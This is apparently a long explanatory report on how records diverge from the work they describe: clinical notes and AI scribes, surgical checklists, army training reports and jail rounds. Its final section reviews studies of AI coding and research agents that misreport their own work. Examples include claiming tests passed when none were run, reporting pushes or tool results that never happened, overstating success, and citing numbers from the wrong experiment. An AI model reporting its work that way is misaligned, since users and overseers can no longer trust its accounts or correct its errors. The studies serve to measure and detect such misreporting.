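Checking whether the extra text is true requires comparing it with the visit. Berdahl and colleagues did this for 180 visits at two American teaching hospitals, conducted by nine emergency medicine residents, who are licensed doctors still training in their specialty. The researchers recorded the conversations, and trained observers ticked off each step of the physical examination. The residents knew they were being watched, but believed the study was about how they interviewed and examined patients, not about their notes.

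The note's review of systems covers symptoms in up to 14 body systems, such as the respiratory system or the skin. The typical note covered all 14, but the typical recording contained questions or remarks about five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. The observers confirmed 53.2% of the physical examination entries that described something they could have seen, such as listening to the chest.

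Much of the first gap came from doctors writing that all other systems were negative. More than half of the notes included this statement, which Berdahl and colleagues counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Excluding it raises the confirmed share to 54.2%. Elsewhere the scoring favoured the doctors. For example, when a symptom could belong to several systems, the researchers counted as many systems as possible for the visit and as few as possible for the note.

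Whether a recorded examination had taken place depended heavily on why the patient had come. The table gives the number of examination entries in the notes that the observers could not confirm, out of the total.

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat symptoms | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
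| Abdominal or genitourinary symptoms | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Observers may have missed some quick examinations, but that doesn't explain this pattern well, because the same observers confirmed all eight ear, nose and throat examinations in patients with ear, nose or throat complaints. The doctors mostly examined what was relevant to the complaint, then signed notes that covered much more. The nine doctors came from one training programme and can't represent the whole profession. Three other residents took part but withdrew their data, citing privacy, once they learned the study's real purpose.

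Other comparisons mostly found missing entries. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 bedside encounters on surgical ward rounds in two Australian hospitals. On these rounds, a junior doctor usually writes the note while a senior one talks. Reviewers identified 1,230 points that could seriously affect the patient's progress if nobody wrote them down. The note-takers recorded 67.6% of these correctly, left out 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", but her note said that she denied nausea. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% for one junior doctor to 88.9% for another.

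No one gains by leaving a planned scan out of a note, so most of these look like ordinary recording errors. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* covered 49 recorded visits to US Veterans Affairs clinics, where doctors earn salaries, and most of the notes also omitted at least one aspect of the encounter. The emergency residents' notes erred mainly in the other direction, towards what a payer or a defence lawyer would like to see. This is consistent with work done for the record, but the studies covered different kinds of visit and used different scoring.

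The missing entries also make the rule about unwritten care unreliable. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review from 2009, covers a study that compared records with audio recordings of the same visits. The records contained only 31% of the advice on stopping smoking and 29% of the counselling about alcohol that doctors had given. Anyone who applied the rule would have concluded that most of the patients who got this advice never had it. Invented advice was rare, however. When a doctor had not discussed smoking, the record correctly omitted it 99% of the time.

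### How a default becomes a finding

Many electronic notes begin as a template, a prepared text that the doctor edits. A template can add an examination that never took place to the record, as in the case of the man with stomach pain.

A doctor seeing a patient with abdominal pain opens a template, and the software fills in a normal result for each part of the body, including "throat clear". She examines the patient's abdomen, replaces the line about it with what she found and leaves the rest unchanged. Deleting the line about the throat would take a few seconds and leave a gap that someone might later hold against her. She then signs the whole note, which makes her responsible for the default lines as well as what she wrote.

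The line can now support a bill if the insurer's rules give credit for each system examined. It can also support a legal defence because it makes the doctor look thorough. A colleague may copy it into a new note at the next visit. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* warns that clinicians can copy a whole physical examination this way, even though the patient's condition may have changed.

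Suppose the man returns a week later with a swollen throat. His new doctor sees "throat clear" in the earlier note and concludes that the swelling is recent. In the visits that Berdahl and colleagues observed, only 6 of the 33 ear, nose and throat entries for patients with abdominal or genitourinary symptoms were based on an examination, compared with 52 of 55 abdominal and genitourinary entries. The two kinds of entry look equally reliable in the notes. A default entry does little harm while it is irrelevant, but it can mislead a later reader who has a different question.

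Default text makes up a large part of modern notes. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.7 million notes from an academic medical centre in Oregon. The median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. In 2018, clinicians typed only 29.4% of the text directly, while 55.9% came from templates and 14.7% from copying. Not all of the template text is suspect, because templates can hold blank headings as well as ready-made findings.

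Copying may have increased even faster at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched more than 104 million notes for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Duplicate text rose from 33.0% of the total in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Correcting a mistake in the original note doesn't correct the copies, and the software gives clinicians no way to mark a statement as wrong.

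Proving that billing caused this is harder. After adjusting for several other factors, Rule and colleagues found that notes for visits billed at level 4 were 28% longer than notes for level 3, which pays less. But sicker patients also need longer notes. Berdahl and colleagues could not measure how much of the false text came from templates. None of these studies traced a default line from the template to a claim.

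A change in payment rules offers a partial test of whether doctors write longer notes to get paid. Since January 2021, the level of payment for office visits has not depended on how many body systems a doctor reviews or examines. Emergency departments followed in January 2023, and *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* describes the old numerical standards as encouraging copying and "rote box-checking". If payment had been the main reason for the extra text, doctors should have begun to spend less time on notes. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* tracked 18,392 physicians across the 2021 change. Their documentation time was already falling slightly before the change, and the later reduction was 7 to 16 seconds per visit, depending on the specialty.

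That result is disappointing for anyone who hoped to reduce doctors' evening work, but it is weak evidence about false entries. Default lines take no time to insert, so doctors could stop using them without saving any time. Doctors may also have kept their old templates, and they still feared lawsuits. A better test would repeat the observations in emergency departments under the new rules and count how many examination entries the observers could confirm.

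### What the next shift gets from the note

The nurses in *Voices From the Frontline* also described the risks to patients if staff wrote less. Alghamdi and colleagues interviewed nine nurses from teaching hospitals in Saudi Arabia. One said that on a busy shift she might forget whether she had already increased the infusion rate of Syntocinon, a drug that strengthens contractions in labour. Another said that reddened skin can be the start of a pressure injury, which may get worse if nobody records it. A third worried that keeping notes brief during staff shortages could lead someone to give a dose twice.

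Several of them thought their notes protected both themselves and the patient. One had often heard that nurses write things down to protect themselves, but had come to believe that "you're also protecting your patient". An entry serves both purposes when it is true and useful to a colleague, as with the infusion rate, but the purposes conflict under time pressure. The same nurse said that repetitive forms led some colleagues to write up the physical assessment before doing it, and that some finished their paperwork before attending to the patient. Nine interviews are too few to estimate how common either habit is.

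Steinkamp and colleagues defend copying as a rational response to software that requires a separate note for every visit and every author. A patient's heart condition remains relevant from one visit to the next, and if the latest note leaves it out, a hurried colleague may never see it. They therefore warn against simply banning copied text, because a ban could scatter important information across hundreds of short notes.

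Defensive notes don't always protect their writers. Alghamdi and colleagues cite research on malpractice cases involving electronic records, where incorrect documentation and outdated patient information reportedly accounted for 42% of the problems.

### Notes drafted by AI

An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding* reports survey figures, cited by the US Government Accountability Office, showing that 28% of clinicians used AI for notes or billing codes in 2026, up from 21% in 2024. The office also found relatively few independent studies of the tools' accuracy.

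One such study had 11 AI tools and human clinicians write notes from the same recordings of standardised primary care visits. According to TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, raters who did not know which notes were AI-written scored the AI notes lower for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The tools were also less consistent than people when there was background noise, a face mask or a non-native English speaker. Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with usual note-writing in outpatient clinics. In a summary of their results, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, Xi (2026) reports that the scribes somewhat improved measures of burnout but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

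Some of these errors are hard to spot. Rebecca Andrews, a physician who had no part in the study of 11 tools, told TechTarget about a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. Nobody benefits from that entry, so it is an ordinary mistake and not work for the record. But as with a template's default, the clinician signs the note and a later reader has no reason to doubt the entry.

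People disagree about whether AI scribes also push notes toward higher billing. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, using 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco. It measured billing in relative value units, which US payers use to price medical services. After adoption, physicians billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week than the comparison group, worth about $3,044 a year for each physician. Part of the weekly increase came from about 0.8 extra visits a week.

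Insurers did not reject the adopters' claims any more often. This is only mildly reassuring, because insurers normally judge a claim by the note, and a false entry would support the claim as well as a true one. Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra billing came from more care, more accurate coding or *upcoding* (billing for more than the visit justified). The physicians also chose for themselves whether to use a scribe.

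Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite reports of two larger effects. Physicians' billing units rose 11% at Riverside Health in Virginia, according to the company that sells the scribe, and recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit in a study at Texas Oncology. They point out that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions, so a fuller note may be more accurate. That explanation is plausible, because more than a quarter of the important points from the ward rounds filmed in Australia never reached the notes.

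Insurers and hospitals, which both have money at stake, draw opposite conclusions. Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* that a Blue Cross Blue Shield study put the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population as one reason for higher billing. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, Allison Oakes, chief research officer at the analytics company Trilliant Health, says that patients aren't necessarily getting more or better care as billing codes rise. Work done for the record would raise bills without changing care, but so would notes that finally mention care doctors had been giving all along.

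Payers have begun to respond in ways that could make the problem worse. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began paying for many of the more complex visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. A doctor who would write a short, accurate note after a complex visit now has a reason to write a longer one, and a scribe can produce it at almost no cost.

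The recording could settle part of the dispute. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, much as Berdahl and colleagues did with their recorders. Such an audit could show whether the doctor asked about chest pain or the patient mentioned feeling sick, but not whether the doctor looked in the patient's ears, unless someone said so aloud.

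## Checklists and inspection forms signed without the work

Unlike a clinical note, a checklist has no room to express doubt, and a tick looks the same whether a step took two careful minutes or never happened. Checklists are easy to audit because anyone can count the ticks and report a percentage. Checking that the ticks are accurate takes more effort, since someone has to be in the room or watch a recording. Researchers have done this repeatedly with the World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist.

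### Three pauses in an operation

WHO published its surgical safety checklist in 2008. *Improving communication components of the surgical safety checklist in the perioperative setting* (Jolly and Carrick, 2024) describes how the checklist's 19 items are divided among three moments when the operating team should stop and talk.

Sign-in comes before the anaesthetic. The patient confirms their name, the operation, the part of the body and their consent, and can raise any worries. Staff check the anaesthesia machine and go over allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding. Time-out comes just before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, the team confirms the patient and procedure again, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what might go wrong. At sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the count of sponges, needles and instruments,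 and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

Some of these items catch a particular mistake, such as operating on the wrong knee. Others are meant to get people talking, on the theory that a nurse who has introduced herself will find it easier to speak up later. In its manual, WHO therefore asks the whole team to stop other tasks and confirm every item together instead of relying on memory.

A ticked box records very little about how a check was done. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, studied a Copenhagen hospital where the checklist appears only on a computer screen and one nurse ticks all the boxes. The record has no field for when somebody raised an item, who was in the room or whether they were listening.

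### Ticks compared with operations

The widest gap comes from an Australian hospital whose patient notes showed 100% compliance with the checklist. When observers watched operations there, they found 3.5%, as Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) report in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*

A figure that low could occur even if teams did most of the items. If a checklist counts as complete only when the team does all 19 items, a team that did each item 84% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the list in fewer than 4% of operations. But the notes would still be wrong about the other 96% of operations.

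The hospital then went through four cycles of planning a change, trying it, studying the result and adjusting. It replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and marketing campaign across the professions, coached particular staff and changed the process in response to staff feedback. Observers audited the process five times during these cycles, and compliance rose to 63%. In surveys, staff said they thought the new process made patients safer and that it fitted easily into their work.

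Brown and colleagues had no comparison hospital, and the changes overlapped, so nobody can say which one mattered most. Some of the improvement may also have come from people behaving better in front of observers. Staff can wipe the laminated form clean and reuse it for the next patient, so it helps the people in the room but leaves no evidence for an auditor who arrives a month later.

Other hospitals have smaller gaps in the same direction. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (Giles, Munn and colleagues, 2017) found 86% completion in medical records and 27% by observation. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017) describes an American hospital that had previously reported 97.6% compliance, where audio recordings showed that teams precisely followed the checklist 73.6% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable across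 studies because each study defined completion differently.

Pickering, Robertson and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, observed 294 operations in five UK hospitals to see whether teams did the checklist's pauses and how well they did them. Teams attempted a time-out in 257 operations (87.4%), but communicated all the required information in only 141. They attempted a sign-out in 26 (8.8%). How often teams attempted the pauses did not differ detectably by surgical specialty, but it did differ by hospital, with time-out attempts ranging from 42% of operations at one hospital to 100% at another.

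The Copenhagen study compared video and records of the same 45 gynaecological operations. On average, teams completed 47% of the items on a local 28-item version of the checklist, while the records had 89% ticked. The records also contained a sign-out for 42 operations, but the video showed only 36, so at least six of the recorded sign-outs never took place.

| Item | Completed on video | Ticked in the record |
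|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Pulse oximeter check | 1 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Team introductions | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Patient's position, at time-out | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Sponge, needle and instrument count, at sign-out | 15 of 36 | 42 of 42 |

Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff did check the pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen in the blood, but silently. They discussed the patient's position, but too early to qualify. They counted the sponges and announced the result in every operation, though often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, when the count could still change. A nurse who ticked these boxes was recording work that had been done. The missing introductions are harder to excuse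 because they have to be spoken, although some teams may have made them earlier in the day.

In 31 operations, the nurse ticked nearly every sign-in box. In the other 14, she left most of the anaesthesia boxes blank, always including the one for blood loss. The teams almost never mentioned blood loss aloud, so on that item the blank boxes matched the video better than the ticks did. A manager who ranked nurses by completed boxes would have given the lowest ranks to those with the more accurate records.

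### Ontario's mandate

If staff tick many items without doing them, hospitals could adopt the checklist on paper without making patients safer. Surgeons have argued for more than a decade about whether this happened in Ontario.

The surgical safety checklist became well known through a WHO study published in 2009, which compared patients at eight hospitals before and after its introduction. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering some 215,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be chance,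 and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Meanwhile, almost all the large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100%.

*Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, didn't believe the compliance figures. His doubts are supported by *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), for which Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada in 2011, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the list incompletely, and several said that staff marked it complete anyway. "Nurses are biased to mark it complete," an Ontario surgeon explained, because otherwise a manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead. A surgeon in British Columbia said that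 the list counted as complete once some part of it was done.

A rough calculation shows that empty ticks could account for the result. Suppose that carrying out the checklist cuts deaths by 46%, the fall in the WHO study, and that a tick alone does nothing. If Ontario's teams carried it out in 18% of operations, deaths would fall by about 8%, which is close to what happened. At the 27% rate that observers found in Australia, the fall would be about 12%, still well within the Ontario study's margin of error. But the data would also fit if every team had used the checklist faithfully and it had prevented few or no deaths.

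There are good reasons to doubt the 46%. In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, the surgeons David Urbach and Justin Dimick pointed out that deaths after surgery had been falling for years, so improvements that would have happened anyway can look like effects of the checklist in before-and-after studies. They also thought such a large effect was implausible because modern hospitals already required most of the steps. The one published randomised trial, at two hospitals, found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths, and its analysis left out patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist.

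Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had worked on the WHO study, answered that the Ontario study measured outcomes too soon and included many outpatient procedures, where few patients die whatever the team does. Both points are fair, but Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer intervals. Among inpatients, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, which again could be due to chance.

The two sides also disagree about results from South Carolina. Deaths across the state didn't fall when hospitals introduced checklists, but they fell by 22% among inpatients at the hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training. Haynes and Gawande take this as evidence that a checklist works when hospitals get help using it, while Urbach and Dimick attribute it to the many other ways in which hospitals willing to finish a long programme differ from the rest. Haynes and Gawande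 have better evidence from Scotland, where inpatient surgical deaths fell by 39% during a supported national programme, with no such change among patients admitted without surgery. That comparison makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, though it can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

The WHO study found a benefit even though compliance was imperfect. According to WFSA's *Patient Safety*, its teams met all six tracked safety indicators in only 56.7% of cases after the checklist was introduced, up from 34.2% before. Teams can apparently benefit from doing more of the right things without doing all of them, so incomplete use in Ontario need not have eliminated the whole effect.

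Video lets researchers compare patient outcomes with what surgical teams did. Surgical Safety Technologies, which sells an operating-room recording system, summarises a study of 4,581 patients in which better checklist performance on the recordings was associated with fewer deaths. Emergencies may explain part of this association, because a team whose patient is bleeding badly may have no time to pause for the full checklist, and that patient is also more likely to die.

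Checklists ticked without the work and an inflated estimate in the WHO study probably each explain some of the difference between that study and Ontario's results. How much each explains is unknown, because nobody observed a sample of Ontario's operations at the time. The compliance reports don't settle it. The published percentages that Urbach and colleagues cite come from 2013, more than two years after the mandate began, and nearly every large hospital reported 99% or 100%, which leaves almost no variation to compare with death rates.

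### Safety work and the safety of work

Ontario's hospitals could report excellent compliance without knowing whether patients were safer. *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019), by Drew Rae and David Provan, provides terms for this distinction. Safety work is everything an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits, training sessions, risk assessments and forms. The safety of work is whether people doing the job come to harm. Rae and Provan argue that organisations do safety work not only to prevent injuries but also to express a commitment to safety, satisfy regulators and customers, and keep their own procedures running. An activity can therefore continue for years without anyone showing that it reduces harm.

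When an anaesthetist warns of heavy bleeding during a time-out and a nurse fetches more blood, the time-out is safety work that also improves the safety of the work. If a nurse ticks the same boxes alone, it is only safety work. Safety work is a broader category than work for the record, since a safety talk may leave no record. It isn't necessarily dishonest, and regulators need some way of knowing what hospitals do. But managers see the safety work every day and the harm only rarely, so they may take a full set of forms as proof that the harm is under control.

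Audits can reinforce this mistake. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its system for controlling itself. They check whether a procedure exists, whether someone signs to confirm it and whether someone else reviews the signatures. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Power described two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling, staff produce paperwork for the auditor while the real work carries on separately. In colonisation, the demands of the audit change the work itself. These correspond closely to Campbell's two laws, the corruption of the measure and the corruption of the process.

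The surgical audits mostly look like decoupling. In *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out*, Tully, Ng and colleagues (2021) observed complete sign-outs in 71 of 110 operations at an English hospital trust in 2017, before they tried to improve them. The trust's own audit the next year reported 90 to 100% compliance with the checklist. Tully and colleagues suspect that such audits persist because hospitals face disciplinary and financial consequences for missing the standard. Turley and Brindle (2026) note in *Mining the Gap* that the person who reports compliance usually belongs to the team that did the checklist, and may be under pressure to report good news.

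Inspecting paperwork can be useful when there is an independent record to check it against. A financial auditor can compare a company's ledger with statements from its bank, which has no reason to make the company look better. A surgical checklist usually has no such independent record, so the auditor can only compare it with the hospital's own claims.

### Army training and prison rounds

In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College found much the same problem among army officers, after talking with them about the training, inspections and reports that headquarters required. An earlier War College study had calculated that a company, a unit of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers, had 297 days of mandatory training to fit into a year with 256 available days. Commanders still had to certify that the training was done.

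Officers described the results with euphemisms such as "checking the box". In one account, a squad picked its cleverest soldier to take an online course nine times for the others, so that everybody had a certificate. Wong and Gerras argued that officers had become numb to the dishonesty because they no longer saw a signature on a training report as a question of honour. Headquarters received reports that all the training had taken place, so it had little reason to stop adding more.

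The study relied on discussions, so it can't show how many reports were false. The total of 297 days is stronger evidence than any of the anecdotes. No commander could fit the whole list into the year, so if every company reported full compliance, some reports had to be wrong.

In other cases, video shows that the work wasn't done. Officers at the Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal jail in New York, had to count the prisoners in its special housing unit several times a night and walk past the cells about every half hour. On the night of 9 August 2019, two officers signed forms stating that they had made the counts. One of the prisoners was the financier Jeffrey Epstein, whom staff found dead in his cell the next morning. According to the federal indictment filed that November, video showed that nobody counted the prisoners or walked past the cells between about 10.30 at night and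 6.30 in the morning. The officers spent much of the shift at their desk, browsing the internet and apparently sleeping for a time. In 2021 they admitted falsifying the records, in an agreement that let them avoid trial.

The jail was badly short of staff and both officers were working overtime. Exhaustion might explain why they missed rounds, but not why they signed the forms, since they could have left them blank.

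### Overload, bad timing and lying

Workers can tick off a step they haven't done because they had no time for it, because it came at the wrong moment, or because they chose to lie when they could have done it. A remedy for one of these causes can be useless for another, or make it worse.

When there is too much to do, the organisation has to remove requirements or add people. Wong and Gerras urged the army to show restraint in issuing new requirements. Punishing a commander who reports 297 days of training in a 256-day year would mostly teach other commanders to falsify more carefully. More instruction doesn't help either if people already know what to do. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, a survey in China, found that staff scored 76% on a knowledge test but only about 45% implemented the procedure. It attributes the gap to hierarchy, workflow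 and a shortage of doctors, who must fit surgery around ward rounds and outpatient clinics.

When a checklist step is badly timed, most teams fail at that step while managing the others. The surgical sign-out is a likely example, since UK teams attempted it in fewer than one operation in ten. Tully and colleagues measured how busy each person was at the end of seven vascular operations, examining 28 minutes around each of three events. The whole team was free to take part for three of those minutes around the nurses' count, ten around the final closing of the wound, and two while moving the patient onto a trolley. A team can therefore hardly ever follow a rule that everyone must pause during the count.

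They therefore moved the sign-out to just after the last stitch, before anyone removed the surgical drapes, and added a second conversation in the recovery room. Active participation rose from 21 of 34 operations to 31 of 34. Complete sign-outs rose from 23 to 29, though that increase could be due to chance. In the orthopaedic department, which kept the old sign-out for comparison, complete sign-outs rose from 63% to 73% even though active participation fell from 70% to 46%. A drawback of the new timing is that a senior surgeon who leaves a junior colleague to close the wound may already have gone.

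Sometimes a check is missed because nobody is responsible for starting it. In *The surgical safety checklist*, a survey of gynaecological surgery teams, 20 operating-room nurses gave reasons why sign-in fell short. Sixteen said that the surgeon wasn't there, 14 that no one initiated it, and 10 that there were too many operations. A hospital could fix the first two problems by naming a person to lead sign-in and refusing to begin without the surgeon, but that would only add to the strain if the main problem was too many operations.

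Deliberate falsification should have consequences, and the work should be checked against a record the worker doesn't control, such as one from a camera, a door sensor or an occasional observer. Falsification is most plausible where colleagues with the same workload manage the task, or where a recording shows that there was time to do it. An employer who assumes lying from the start may never find out about the other two causes. The Ontario nurse who expects a manager to challenge any unticked box already has a reason to tick it, and a harsher manager would strengthen that reason. If she could leave a box blank and write "surgeon absent" beside it without getting into trouble, the hospital would learn which problem it had.

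## How AI agents' reports differ from what they did

Researchers can almost always check an AI agent's final report against the harness log, whereas a surgical checklist usually has no independent record to compare it with. Several studies published in 2026 did this by looking in the log for the actions that would make statements in the report true. Two of them used sessions from real software projects. Agents sometimes report work they never did, but more often they seem to do something real and describe it wrongly.

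### Matching claims to tool calls

Suppose a coding agent finishes with "I fixed the date parser, left the settings file alone, and all tests pass." If these three claims are true, the log should contain an edit to the parser file, no edit to the settings file, and both a command that started the tests and a result without failures.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) applied this method to SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while coding agents worked on their projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls. A language model listed the claims in each final report, 20,641 in all. About 63% described an action, 32% an outcome such as a fixed bug, and 5% something the agent had not done. When a claim named a file or a command, a simple program searched the log for it. A language model judged most of the other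 claims, slightly more than half of the total.

That judge accepted too many claims as supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of its rulings by hand and found support in the log for 36% of the claims, where the judge had found it for 67%. Overall, the judge found no support for 35% of claims, but this figure is probably too low, so they drew no conclusions from it. The same error would be a problem for any developer who uses a language model to grade agents from their logs.

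### Reports of actions that never took place

In one of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich read themselves, the agent reported "All tests pass." The log contained twelve actions, including file reads, and every command was a text search through the test files. The agent never started a test runner. In another session, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote copy of the project, but it had only compared the files and checked their status. The researchers think the agents may have assumed these results, and they draw no conclusion about intent.

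Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied the most extreme case, where an agent reports a tool's result without having run any tool. The study tested thirteen models, most of them now old, with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent had received no tool output but its final answer stated an action or result that had to come from a tool. Empty answers, placeholders, refusals and statements of intent did not count. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. The true rates may be higher, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

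The harness caused much of the fabrication. If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call. For example, a model that requested the weather in Mumbai and then guessed the reply invented a temperature, but it would have received the real one if the harness had paused after the request. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it could use its built-in tool-call format. The fabrication rates therefore reflect both the model and this harness.

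The simulated tools could also have distorted the results. To test this, Gurram ran a pilot in which four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones such as a search engine and a Python interpreter. A run counted as fabricated if no tool call succeeded and the agent still gave a confident answer. The rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference small enough to be chance. When the two runs of a task differed, the model had usually called a tool in one and not in the other, a choice it made before seeing any output. The rates were not close for every model, as GPT-4.1 fabricated in 23.8% of simulated runs and 15.0% of real ones. The pilot also used different tasks from the main experiment, so it can't confirm the rates found there.

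### Real work, overstated results

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from user complaints that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had identified in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. The earlier study found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work. Yang and colleagues took 1,221 of the misreporting cases and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. After they removed claims they couldn't confirm or refute from the surviving records, 339 claims from 258 cases remained.

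| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after the agent sent the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A to-do list that grew from 6 items to "14", when the agent had added four |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One audio component named as the cause of silence, with no test that isolated it |
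| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. In many of these cases the agent had done real work. One agent tried to fix a plug-in that froze its host program at startup, then tested it with a stand-in for that program. The plug-in started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should now start normally. The user tried it at once, and the program froze again. A grader with a criterion for "tested the fix" would have found a real test that passed in the log.

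These shares don't show how common each problem is overall, because a case counted only if the user noticed the error and the agent admitted it. Users are more likely to notice that a program still freezes than that the agent wrongly explained why it froze. Yang and colleagues therefore also drew sessions at random and checked 435 reports against the records. In 162 (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. This sample also comes from SWE-chat, so it isn't independent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. Most of SWE-chat comes from a single product, Claude Code.

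Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to resolve a challenged claim. Some of those messages went toward finishing the work, since an agent that has sent changes to the wrong place has to fix that as well as correct its report.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Research agents now run experiments and write papers about them. In a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and a language-model judge passed 21 of the 135 submissions for integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agents had made up their results by taking 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and searching the agents' own files for the source of each.

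Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors, not results. Of the remaining 211, the annotators traced 158 to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 did not appear there at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

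In one paper, for example, the agent reported the baseline run's fidelity of 0.9992 as the result of its proposed method. Other agents reported a single run's result as an average over several runs, or a standard deviation as a mean. Even the six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

An automatic check that simply searched the agent's files for each number in the paper accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching entry in the files, then repeats the search with slightly altered values to see whether a wrong number would have matched just as well. The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators agreed with it on 78.

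It also failed to certify most of the sound numbers, so a developer who treated every uncertified number as false would punish a lot of honest reporting. A language model given the same evidence as the annotators accepted nearly all the sound numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

### What agents leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study scored omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the agent's final report refers to. The average score was 0.906, which mostly reflects short reports rather than concealment. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report had four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so four accurate claims would leave 55 of the 59 actions unmatched, a score of 0.93. A developer who asked for a bug fix seldom wants a list of every file the agent opened.

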